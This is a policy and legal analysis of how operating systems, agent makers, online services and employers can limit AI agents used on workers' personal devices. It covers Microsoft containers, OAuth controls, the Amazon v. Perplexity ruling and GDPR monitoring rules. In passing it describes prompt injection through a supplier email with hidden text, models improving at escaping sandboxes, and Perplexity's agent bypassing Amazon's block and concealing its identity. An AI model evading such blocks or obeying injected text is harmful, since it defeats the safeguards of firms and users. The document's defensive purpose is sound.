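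A container is a boundary around a running program. The agent's developer lists the files and internet addresses the agent needs, and Windows blocks access to everything else while it runs. Neither the model nor any code it writes can extend the list. The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. It can edit the site's files and read the production server's settings, but if it tries to change those settings as a shortcut, Windows blocks the change.

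In June Microsoft described two levels of isolation for agents. Process isolation keeps the agent in the user's session but restricts which files and network addresses it can reach. This method is fast enough for a programmer who is waiting for each result. Session isolation gives the agent a separate account and keeps it away from the user's clipboard, keyboard and screen. Windows then records the agent's actions under its own identity instead of the user's. Microsoft also plans small virtual machines for riskier work, because researchers have found that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

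OpenClaw, which companies were banning in February, became one of the first agents to run within limits set by Windows. According to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*, its creator approached Microsoft informally, and the two built a Windows app that runs the agent inside containers. The limits apply to people who install this new version. By October, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot also supported the container system, and Millward lists Claude Code, Manus and Perplexity among those still to come.

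On an unmanaged laptop, though, no one requires an agent to use a container. Developers or IT administrators set the limits, and the family laptop has no IT administrator. Even for managed PCs, Microsoft said in October only that Intune policies for the containers would arrive "soon". Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session and whose tool calls "can run inside containers", wording that leaves developers free not to use them.

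Containers also do little to protect accounts the user has connected. A rule that lets an agent contact the mail provider allows it to delete a thousand messages as well as read one, so it would not have protected Summer Yue's inbox.

Microsoft says that Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, tries to detect prompt injection for consumers who use it as their main antivirus. No one has to turn this feature on. Microsoft gives no figures for how often it succeeds.

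### Permissions on Macs and phones

Apple's main tool on the Mac is a set of permissions that the user grants to each program. How many of them an agent needs depends on how it works:

| Permission | What it allows | An agent that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen recording (Mac) | Seeing the windows of other programs | ChatGPT's desktop app, to operate other programs |
| Accessibility (Mac and Android) | Reading the buttons and text in other programs, clicking and typing | ChatGPT's desktop app on a Mac, or an Android agent that taps through apps |
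| Full disk access (Mac) | Opening protected data, such as stored mail and messages | Muse's Mac app, if the user allows it to search the whole disk |
| App functions (Android 16 and later) | Calling particular actions that another app offers | An assistant that works with apps directly |
| None | Nothing on the device | A cloud agent with an OAuth grant |

A Mac normally requires an administrator's approval before a program gets accessibility or full disk access. On a personal Mac, the worker gives that approval. Recent versions of macOS also prompt users from time to time to confirm that a program should keep recording the screen. On a managed Mac, an employer can grant accessibility access in advance. It can also forbid screen recording, but only a person at the machine can allow it.

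iPhones have traditionally been stricter. An ordinary app can't tap through other apps or read their contents, though the user can choose to broadcast the screen. Agents such as Dots and Muse therefore do most of their work on an iPhone through connected accounts, outside Apple's permission system.

Android restricts apps less. An app with accessibility access can read the screen and press buttons in other apps. The user turns this access on in the phone's settings after seeing a warning. Google designed it for people with disabilities and can't simply remove it to restrain agents, because some people can't use a phone without it. App functions are narrower, since each app decides which actions to offer and Google limits which programs may call them.

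These permissions apply to a whole program, whatever the person is using it for. If the clerk allows an agent to read the screen while comparing hotels, the agent can still read it on Monday when the invoicing service is open. Apple and Google know which program asked for permission, but not whether the window behind it belongs to somebody's employer.

### What a business account adds

Agent makers could close some of that gap because they see the task itself. They have built many of the controls an employer would want, but mostly for accounts that employers pay for. The terms below are those Anthropic set for Claude and Google set for Gemini in 2025.

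| Product | Personal account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Dots | The user connects apps and decides what a dot may do alone; OpenAI may train on chats unless the user opts out | Administrators control apps; dots start switched off for large companies; OpenAI doesn't train on the content by default |
| Claude | The user chooses whether Anthropic may train on chats, which it then keeps for up to five years instead of 30 days | Administrators decide which connectors staff can use; the Enterprise plan has audit logs and retention settings; no training by default |
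| Gemini | Google keeps activity for 18 months by default, and human reviewers see some of it; the user can change this | Administrators can turn Gemini off and set how long to keep chats; Google doesn't train on the content without permission |
| Muse | The user picks the apps and whether Muse may send mail or only read it | Meta's launch announcement describes no role for an employer |

If the clerk opted into model training on Claude, extracts from a year of supplier correspondence could stay with Anthropic for five years without the firm having any say. On a business plan, the firm makes such choices itself.

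Confirmation before an action is different because makers such as Meta offer it to personal users too. When Anthropic began testing Claude as an extension for Chrome in August 2025, the extension asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial websites. A block like that might have stopped the clerk's agent from entering payments, but only if Anthropic classed the invoicing service as a financial site.

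Anthropic also measured the effect of its new safeguards. Across 123 test cases, deliberate prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without them and 11.2% with them. Both the models and the attacks have changed since then, so neither figure describes an agent in late 2026. Still, the tests illustrate something an agent's maker can do that an employer can't. Anthropic could halve the rate for everyone using the extension without managing their laptops.

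Which rules apply depends on whether the user signs in with a personal or a work account, not on the software. In August 2026 Microsoft was merging its consumer and business Copilot apps into one, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature*. Two people in the same office could therefore use the same app under quite different rules, and so could one person who switches to a private account in the evening.

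### Can a maker recognise an employer's data?

If the clerk connects a work account, the agent maker can often tell that the mailbox belongs to an organisation. An address at the firm's own domain is a strong hint, and the sign-in systems can supply better evidence if the agent maker requests it. A Microsoft work account carries the ID number of its organisation, while all personal Microsoft accounts share a single number. Google's sign-in can give the domain of a business account.

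A company domain doesn't show whether the organisation objects to staff connecting an assistant. The owner of a one-person business can have one too, and some firms let staff connect whatever helps. If a clerk drags a folder of invoices into the chat, or the agent reads them in an open browser tab, there is no account number to check. The firm's name would still be on every invoice, so the model could probably infer that the user is working for someone else.

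A maker could use either clue to have its agent ask once, before the first work invoice, whether the employer allows this. The question would take little effort and would prompt well-intentioned employees who have never thought about it to do so, but dishonest or hurried users would click yes regardless.

A maker could also let a firm register its domain and block personal accounts from connecting the firm's mailboxes. OpenAI's managed workspaces already have a related check on account domains. Google has long let companies block private Google accounts on their own networks. The company's equipment adds a list of permitted domains to staff web traffic, and Google refuses sign-ins from any other domain. This doesn't work on the clerk's home connection, where the firm has no equipment to add the list. A domain register would work there because the agent maker would check accounts on its own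 servers. But the maker would be turning away paying customers at the request of a firm that may pay it nothing.

### Agents with no one to switch them off

A company that runs a service can remove a feature for everybody at once. OpenAI retired its Atlas browser this way. In August 2026, Microsoft took "Ask Copilot", a search box driven by its assistant, off the Windows taskbar. Windows Central reports that updates to the Copilot apps removed it and restored the ordinary search box. *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11* (Claessens, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft announced the removal of eight AI commands from File Explorer, although the functions remained available elsewhere.

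Those features belonged to Microsoft, but OpenClaw is open source, so anyone may keep, change and share a copy. Its developers can ship safer defaults in the next version, and most users will probably accept them. But the developers can't withdraw the version already on the clerk's laptop or stop someone from publishing one without the safeguards.

The company that supplies the model can limit such an agent by closing an account or refusing requests from a particular program, but OpenClaw's users can then connect it to another company's model. A user can also run a model on the laptop with a program such as LM Studio. This is better for the firm's confidentiality because no text leaves the machine, but it makes the agent harder to stop because there is no account to close.

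Running a capable model at home has required expensive hardware, which has kept this group small. Computer makers are trying to change that. In its October announcement, *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, Microsoft promotes PCs ranging from always-on mini desktops to "deskside supercomputers" that can run strong models locally, and promises that Copilot will use local models too.

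A local agent still runs on the operating system, and LM Studio is among the programs that support Microsoft's containers. Windows could in principle confine every agent, even if its developer didn't agree. But it would first have to recognise them, and an agent of a few dozen lines looks much like any other script. Confining all scripts would break a lot of ordinary software, and the owner could use administrator rights to turn the restriction off. On a machine its owner fully controls, operating-system limits mainly help owners who want protection from the agent.

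### How much to rely on makers

The argument for relying on makers is that their controls reach more people. The clerk's firm can set rules for a dozen people, and only where they use its systems. OpenAI can change how a dot behaves for every subscriber in one evening, including those whose employers have never heard of dots. Whether a cloud agent gets access through an OAuth grant, a password or an API key, its instructions pass through the maker's servers, where the maker can log them, ask for approval or stop them. Most people also keep the default settings, so a cautious default protects many users who would never look for one.

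Makers, however, earn money when people use agents more. *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026) describes Copilot as the core of Microsoft's long-term AI strategy, and WinFuture's *Windows-Chef* (2026) reports that the company wants both people and agents to use Windows. Microsoft's handling of its own assistant shows some of the tension between promoting agents and letting employers restrict them. One policy in Microsoft's reference lets an IT department uninstall the consumer Copilot app, but only if the user didn't install it and hasn't opened it for 28 days, and the user may reinstall it. The changes to the taskbar and File Explorer show that Microsoft can withdraw AI features. But it attributed the taskbar change to user feedback and a redesign, so that change is weak evidence that it would withdraw a popular feature because employers were worried about it.

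The companies that set limits on agents also make competing agents. Microsoft decides what a rival's agent must do to appear in Windows's list of connectors, including getting a trusted signature, while it gives Copilot new powers over local files. Google makes Gemini and also sets Android's rules for calling other apps. So far Microsoft has made its containers widely available. The code is open source and also works on macOS and Linux, and OpenAI was among the first to use it. A small developer without the staff to meet Microsoft's packaging and signing requirements may still have more trouble than OpenAI using these safeguards.

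Even a maker with no conflict of interest would have to choose one default for very different people. The agent in Windows Settings is on by default, which seems reasonable because it changes a setting only on request and the user can reverse the change. A default for payments is harder to choose. A rule that an agent must ask before every payment would suit someone who books two holidays a year. But a clerk entering thirty invoices would get thirty nearly identical requests, and the one for an invoice with altered bank details would look like all the others.

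## Can the services an agent signs in to refuse it?

Whatever default an agent's maker chooses, the invoicing service can try to block the agent, because the service's supplier runs the servers, writes the terms of use and decides which sign-ins to accept. In the leading case on whether the law supports such a refusal, Amazon tried to keep an AI browser out of its customers' shopping accounts, although the customers wanted it there.

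### Amazon's complaint

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the AI browser Comet, which has an optional agent that the courts call the Assistant. The agent works in the customer's signed-in browser, so it can search for and buy products on Amazon. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public part of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon complained that Comet worked inside customer accounts and that Amazon couldn't tell Comet's activity from a person's.

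PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* recounts the dispute based on Amazon's complaint. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that bypassed it. Amazon wrote to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October, and sued in a federal court in California on 4 November. Perplexity replied with a blog post, "Bullying Is Not Innovation".

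Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The CFAA applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access they have. It is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected there. She found that the Assistant's access was probably unlawful because Amazon had refused it, even though customers had let the Assistant into their accounts. She relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform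 may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared it willingly, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The Ninth Circuit paused her order about a week later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Who accessed Amazon's computers

On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously set the injunction aside. Their reasoning depends on how Comet works. When a customer asks the Assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the browser and "sends those screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers" (opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). The servers send back instructions for moving around the site. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, and the browser, rather than Perplexity's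 servers, contacts Amazon.

The judges concluded from this description that Perplexity itself had not accessed Amazon's computers. They also rejected the idea that it had done so through the Assistant, holding that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The Assistant could not be responsible either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

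That often-quoted phrase doesn't settle the matter alone. A company that sent a program into a rival's accounts for its own purposes would presumably still be accessing them, even though the program is a tool. In this case the program ran on the customer's computer, at the customer's request, through the customer's browser.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were an intruder, customers who let its agent in might be criminals too. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the judges distinguished Power Ventures because that court had focused on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for lawsuits, adds that the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm abstract. Amazon's own expert could not reproduce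 all the security risks that Amazon alleged.

### What the ruling leaves open

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Because they found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon, they didn't need to decide whether Amazon's refusal would have made access unauthorised. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law, which covers wrongs such as interfering with somebody's property. A footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate its users through its terms of service. The ruling is also only a pre-trial assessment of Amazon's chances of success, and appeals courts elsewhere in the United States don't have to follow it.

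A service can win a contract claim even when its CFAA claim fails. The Ninth Circuit let a company called hiQ collect public data from LinkedIn despite LinkedIn's CFAA claim. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ.

The biggest gap for the accounts clerk concerns cloud agents. When Muse or a dot opens a website, the maker's computers do contact the service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that this design carries more legal risk than an agent that works through the user's computer. A court might still decide that the user is the one acting, through a machine the maker lends out. Until one does, a maker that wants to avoid liability under the CFAA has a reason to run its agent on the customer's own laptop,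 where websites also find it hardest to detect.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new complaint relies on contract law, and that Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. If Amazon could show that those servers contacted Amazon's directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

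### The same dispute at work

Suppose the wholesale firm has told the clerk not to use private agents for work, and the clerk's agent enters the invoices anyway. Under the August ruling, if the agent runs in the clerk's own browser, the clerk is the one accessing the invoicing service. The firm would have a weak CFAA claim against the agent's maker, and an earlier Supreme Court decision is an obstacle to its claim against the clerk.

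Van Buren v. United States (2021) concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are closed to them, such as a restricted folder, not by opening permitted information for a forbidden reason. The majority worried that the government's reading could make an employee a criminal for sending a private email from a work computer.

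The firm gave the clerk access to the invoices. A rule against agents limits how the clerk may use that access, so breaking it looks more like the sergeant's misuse than like a break-in. The answer could change if the agent opened payroll files that the clerk may not open, or kept using an old key after the clerk had resigned and the firm had withdrawn access. The Supreme Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count, or written limits in a contract or policy as well. A firm therefore has a stronger position under the CFAA if it enforces a limit through a technical setting than if it only states the limit in a memo. Other countries define computer crime differently.

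The firm does have two advantages over Amazon. It can discipline the clerk under the employment contract without having to show that anyone hacked anything, and it controls the work account. Amazon can also close a customer's account, but then it loses the customer.

The company may itself have contractual duties to the service. Amazon has told sellers on its site that their agents must identify themselves, follow its agent policy and stop when Amazon asks. An employee who runs a private agent in the company's seller account could therefore put the company in breach of a contract the employee has never read. Software suppliers could add the same clause to their terms, for example for an invoicing service.

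Enforcing any of these contracts requires proof of what the agent did. HaystackID points out that much of the evidence, such as the user's instructions and the log of the agent's clicks, may be stored on the maker's servers. If the employee used a personal account, the employer has no right to export this evidence. The maker may also delete the log on its usual schedule before anyone asks for it.

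### How a service can recognise an agent

Every browser sends a user-agent string with each request, a short text naming the software and its version. This is the simplest form of agent identification, in which an agent tells a website that it is an agent and whose it is. According to Amazon's complaint, Comet sent the string for Google's Chrome. Ropes & Gray report that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. The appeals judges did not resolve this dispute.

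Perplexity's stated reason for not announcing its agent is that an agent inherits its user's permissions, as Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports. On this view, software may buy whatever its user may buy, and the shop has no more right to know about the software than about the customer's keyboard. There is also a practical reason, since a shop can easily block an agent that is announced. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and critics suspect that Amazon's rules protect that business.

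Websites can also publish a robots.txt file listing the automated visitors they don't want, but software can ignore it. Digiday reports that Amazon added AI companies' bots to its list during 2025, including Google's agent Project Mariner.

A user-agent string is easy to fake, so engineers have been working on ways for agents to sign their requests. The main proposal, Web Bot Auth, applies a 2024 internet standard for signing web requests. An agent's maker creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. The agent uses the secret key to sign part of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and the time. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, and a signature copied from an old request soon expires. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's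 requests in 2025.

Signatures help a site let in agents it trusts, but they are much less useful for keeping others out, because an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose maker doesn't sign. The invoicing service could use a valid OpenAI signature to confirm that a request came from a ChatGPT agent, but not that the clerk's employer had agreed to its use. The user of a self-hosted program such as OpenClaw would hold the secret key, if there was one. Regulators could require agents to identify themselves, but sites would have the same problem with agents whose makers or users ignored the rule.

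### Amazon blocks Muse

On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Meta announced Muse, Amazon began blocking it. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's conditions of use. According to Constantin, Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta had declined.

Amazon objected that Meta's Muse agent doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and collects data from their accounts. Meta stores the login details separately so the model can't see them, but it still holds the login details of another company's customers. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

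Muse was probably easier to block than Comet. Its requests come from Meta's machines, and any website can look up which company owns the IP address a request comes from. Comet's requests come from the customer's home, and Amazon's barrier against it lasted less than a day. An invoicing supplier with a few dozen engineers is unlikely to do better than Amazon.

### Limits on what staff can approve

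OAuth access is the easiest kind for the firm to block, because the agent's maker has to register its app with the mail provider, and the provider's administrator settings apply to that app. In Microsoft's business accounts, an administrator can stop staff from approving any outside apps, or let them approve only apps that come from publishers Microsoft has verified and ask for low-risk permissions. Staff can send the administrator a request for other apps. In mid-2025 Microsoft tightened the default policy it manages for customers, so that users could no longer give outside apps access to the organisation's files on their own. In Google's business accounts, an administrator can trust, limit or block individual apps and set a rule for apps nobody has reviewed.

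These settings work on any device because the mail provider applies them on its own servers. If the firm blocks outside apps, an agent on the clerk's family laptop gets no token even if the clerk clicks "allow". A small firm can do this in an afternoon without touching anyone's computer, so it gives the most protection for the effort of any measure here.

This setting has gaps. If the firm pays for ChatGPT and approves its app, the approval may also admit staff members' private ChatGPT accounts, because both may appear to the mail provider as the same app. The clerk can also forward the week's invoices to a private mailbox that the agent is already allowed to read. Administrators can turn off automatic forwarding, but the clerk can still forward messages by hand. The setting also doesn't stop an agent that signs in with the clerk's password.

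### When the agent uses the clerk's own browser

| Measure | Cloud agent with an OAuth grant | Cloud agent with the clerk's password | Agent in the clerk's own browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outside apps | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Blocking the maker's internet addresses | Can stop it, along with any approved users of the same agent | Usually stops it | No effect, because requests come from the clerk's home |
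| Signed requests | Seldom needed, because the token already names the app | Useful if the maker signs | Useful only if the browser or extension announces the agent |
| Second person's approval of new bank details | Still works | Still works | Still works |

In the last column, nearly everything that depends on recognising the agent fails. Like the firm, the service can't rely on speed to recognise an agent, and makers can slow an agent down anyway. An extension could sign its requests, but if the secret key were on the clerk's laptop, anyone with administrator rights there might copy it.

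Conditional access helps if it keeps the clerk's ordinary browser out of work accounts. Otherwise the service has to protect the action rather than try to detect the agent. It can hold any payment to a changed bank account until a second person approves it, or require a fingerprint on the clerk's phone. An agent on the laptop can't provide the fingerprint, even in the clerk's session, but the clerk may do so without reading the screen, so a second person is safer. A second person would also have caught the supplier email with hidden text by ringing the supplier and learning that it hadn't changed banks.

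### Whose choice is it?

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. In its petition to the Ninth Circuit, quoted by MLex (2026), it described agents as "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive" and argued that website owners are best placed to guard against the damage. This seems right at least for services that move money. A payment service that knows an agent is acting can ask for an extra check, record who did what, and cut off one faulty agent without locking out the customer.

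Two amicus briefs took the other side, supporting Perplexity. The ACLU filed *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools, often by asking volunteers to share access to their own accounts. According to the institute's summary, the brief argues that the hacking laws should not prohibit such work, which happens at the user's direction. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from a digital rights group and joined by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, argues that people operate their own browsers and that making a browser isn't hacking.

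These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The two groups' brief concerns what counts as a crime, and a court could accept all of it and still let Amazon block an agent technically or close an account. The harder disagreement is over contracts. In comments printed under McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that ordinary people could be sued for not checking each website's terms before visiting. He also asks why the law shouldn't back a site owner who has made their wishes perfectly clear, and finds no easy answer.

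The user-choice argument is much weaker at work, because it is strongest for a person's own account and information. The mailbox, the invoices and the suppliers' bank details belong to the firm or to people who dealt with it. The clerk's preference for a particular agent is a good reason for the firm to consider offering it, but doesn't entitle the clerk to use it without the firm's permission.

But the same argument can help the firm when it disagrees with its supplier. The firm may want an agent to handle its invoices while the supplier blocks every agent except the one it sells. The firm is then like the Amazon customer, with its own data behind somebody else's login. The firm and the supplier may also not have considered a clerk who can't see the screen and depends on an agent to read it and press the buttons. A service that blocked every agent would shut out that clerk too.

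## How far may an employer or a state reach into a private machine?

An employer can write almost anything into a staff policy, including an order to remove an AI agent from a family laptop that an accounts clerk uses for work. Checking that the clerk has obeyed is harder, because the firm has to collect information from a machine it doesn't own. In Europe, the firm needs a legal ground for collecting personal data from the laptop. In the United States, it mostly needs the clerk's agreement, though some statutes limit what that agreement can cover.

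### Consent and necessity in Europe

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, applies as soon as the wholesale firm records anything about the clerk, even a list of the programs on the laptop. The firm must rely on one of six legal grounds, and three could fit: the clerk's consent, the employment contract, or the firm's legitimate interests.

In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, issued an opinion that largely ruled out consent as a basis for processing data at work. According to Wikborg Rein's *The WP29 Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2018), the regulators thought consent "highly unlikely" to be valid at work unless employees can refuse without adverse consequences. A clerk who would lose the two days at home by refusing hasn't agreed freely by ticking a box.

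The regulators accepted that the employment contract or legitimate interests can sometimes serve instead. The contract seldom helps with a home laptop, because the firm can pay the clerk and receive their work without knowing what else is installed. To rely on legitimate interests, the firm must name a real interest, show that the measure is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against the clerk's rights. Protecting suppliers' bank details is clearly a real interest, and the GDPR requires the firm to keep personal data secure. But most demands on a home machine are likely to fail the necessity test. If the firm can block outside apps from its mailboxes in an afternoon, it will struggle to explain why it also needs to search the clerk's laptop for ChatGPT.

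The 2017 opinion directly covers workers' own devices and the device-management software employers install on them, as DLA Piper explains. Mondaq's *Data Processing at Work Under the Spotlight* summarises the advice to employers as keeping the measures proportionate, assessing their impact on privacy before introducing them, and giving staff a clear acceptable-use policy. The regulators accepted that protecting company data may justify some monitoring of a worker's device. They considered the monitoring potentially unlawful if it also captures private and family life, and thought employers should in principle stay out of presumably private places, such as the photo folder. They also point out, in the copy published by Poland's data protection authority, UODO, that this kind of monitoring is much less noticeable to staff than a camera.

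The opinion isn't binding, and the regulators wrote it before the GDPR took effect. Their successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed several of the group's guidelines in 2018, but not this opinion. A replacement doesn't seem close, as the EDPB's work programme for 2026 and 2027 lists guidelines on anonymisation, pseudonymisation, children's data and paying to avoid tracking, but none on employment.

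Rulings since then have mostly concerned equipment or accounts that the employer provided. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an engineer whose employer read his messages to his fiancée and brother. He had sent some of them from an account he opened for work, and the firm banned private use. The judges held that an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to zero. They asked whether the engineer had known the extent of the monitoring in advance, and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an agreement between an employer and its works council must also meet the GDPR's ordinary requirements, including necessity, so an employer can't make an excessive scan lawful by negotiating it with staff representatives.

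National regulators have fined employers for monitoring staff too closely, even through company-owned equipment. Europrivacy describes an Italian decision against the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred Italia Sementi, which had put satellite trackers in company vehicles. The trackers recorded times, mileage and driving style on private as well as work trips, and the regulator fined the company and ordered it to erase data. In December 2024, France's regulator fined a property company €40,000 for software that measured staff inactivity and took regular screenshots of their computers. If an employer may not do this with its own cars and computers, it can hardly have more freedom with the clerk's own laptop.

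### When a family shares the laptop

Suppose the firm forbids OpenClaw on any computer its staff use for work, and the clerk's partner has installed it on the family laptop the clerk uses for work. The partner has no contract with the firm, so the firm can only discipline the clerk for something the partner did lawfully on a machine the partner may partly own.

The firm's worry has some basis, because an agent that the partner installed may be able to read the clerk's downloads and browser cookies if both partners are administrators or the household shares one login. But the firm has narrower ways to deal with this. It can ask the clerk to do the firm's work in a separate account on the laptop or through a remote desktop. It could also forbid connecting any private agent to a work account, which would not affect the partner's holiday planning.

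Checking compliance with the wider ban would create a new problem under the GDPR, because the firm would be collecting information about people it doesn't employ. The 2017 opinion mentions family members who use the same device. They have a right to know what the firm holds about them and to object to it. The clerk can't waive those rights for another adult, and the law's exemption for household activities doesn't cover a company's scans.

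Even a tool designed to notify users can produce a false record of consent when people share one login on a laptop. If a clerk's teenager dismissed the notice that Canale and Soulis built into Agent Detector, the firm would have a record of the clerk accepting its policy.

In the United States, the difficulty comes from wiretap law. Federal law generally lets someone capture a conversation if one participant agrees, but California requires everyone's agreement. The clerk can accept software that records the clerk's own messages, but can't consent to recording the partner's, because the clerk isn't a participant in them.

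### Agreements, wiping and expenses in the United States

American employers have more freedom to access workers' devices because most can make a BYOD agreement a condition of the job. The constitutional limit on searches applies only to public employers. A private firm therefore relies on the agreement the worker signed, and a worker who signs without reading it may have agreed to inspection and remote erasure.

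Federal law may offer little help to employees after an employer wipes their personal phones. In *Rajaee v. Design Tech Homes* (2014), a Texas salesman had connected his own iPhone to his employer's mail system. After he resigned, the company reset the phone remotely, and he lost personal photographs and contacts along with the work mail. A federal court ruled for the company on both of his federal claims, holding that the law on stored communications doesn't protect data kept on a phone and that his losses weren't of the kind the federal anti-hacking law covers.

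The stored-communications law gives more protection to private accounts held by an online provider. In *Lazette v. Kulmatycki* (2013), a federal court in Ohio let part of a claim proceed against a supervisor accused of reading a former employee's private Gmail on a company phone she had returned. On that reasoning, a firm that inspects the clerk's laptop shouldn't use a saved sign-in to read the clerk's chats with an agent. California also forbids employers to demand the password to a worker's personal social media, which its statute defines to include email and online accounts. An employer there may still ask for material it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct.

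Section 2802 of California's Labor Code also requires employers to reimburse workers for necessary job expenses. In *Cochran v. Schwan's Home Service* (2014), a state appeals court held that an employer who requires staff to use their own phones for work calls must pay a reasonable share of the bill, even if the plan has unlimited minutes or a relative pays for it. Illinois has had a similar law since 2019. Federal law imposes no general duty to reimburse, but work expenses may not push a worker's pay below the minimum wage.

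These payments don't give the employer control of the device, but they do make it expensive to treat home machines as free, and they could extend to AI agents. A Californian firm that knows its clerk uses a $20-a-month agent subscription to process invoices, and doesn't object because the work gets done, might arguably owe part of the $20. Forbidding the agent would be cheaper, if the firm enforced the ban.

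How a particular demand would fare depends on the facts, but the likely results differ a good deal between the two systems:

| What the employer demands | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No private agent connected to work accounts | Usually fine, because it concerns the firm's own accounts | Usually fine |
| Proof at sign-in that the laptop has its updates | Defensible if the check returns little else | Fine if the worker agrees |
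| A list of every program on the laptop | Hard to justify, harder on a shared machine | Usually fine if the worker agrees |
| Screenshots or recorded messages | Almost certainly excessive | Risky if other people's conversations are captured |
| Power to erase the whole laptop | Hard to justify if the firm can erase work data alone | Often allowed by the agreement |

### Fines for messages on private phones

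Sometimes a regulator pushes an employer to reach further into personal devices than it would choose to. Decades-old rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require brokers and investment advisers to keep their business communications. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026) points out that the brokers' rule has covered messages about a firm's "business as such" since 1961 and that nobody has ever defined the phrase. From 2021 the SEC enforced these rules against firms whose staff discussed business by text or WhatsApp on their own phones, which the industry calls off-channel communication.

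The SEC's sweep of off-channel communications began in December 2021, when JPMorgan admitted widespread failures and agreed to pay $125 million. It ended in January 2025 after about 100 actions, according to Choe and Patrone's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reproduces the SEC's own count of 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties, an average of about $24 million per action. Sidley's total is just over $1.1 billion, roughly what the SEC collected in one round in September 2022. The last round was much smaller, with nine advisers and three brokers agreeing to pay a combined $63 million, according to White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* (2025).

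In the 2022 round, firms collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of their bankers and traders and gave them to the SEC, which never had to manage anyone's phone. Employees could in theory refuse, but their employer faced a large fine and controlled their bonuses. Morgan Stanley later penalised some staff for using private channels, in a few cases by more than a million dollars.

Firms also hired compliance consultants, rewrote their policies and gave staff apps that archive work messages. The sweep improved firms' record-keeping efforts, according to the summary of Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance*. There seem to be no public counts of private messaging before and after the fines, so it's hard to tell how much staff changed their habits, though some clearly didn't. Corporate Compliance Insights' *FINRA Following Off-Channel Enforcement* reports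 that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, still lists failures to capture electronic messages among its recent findings.

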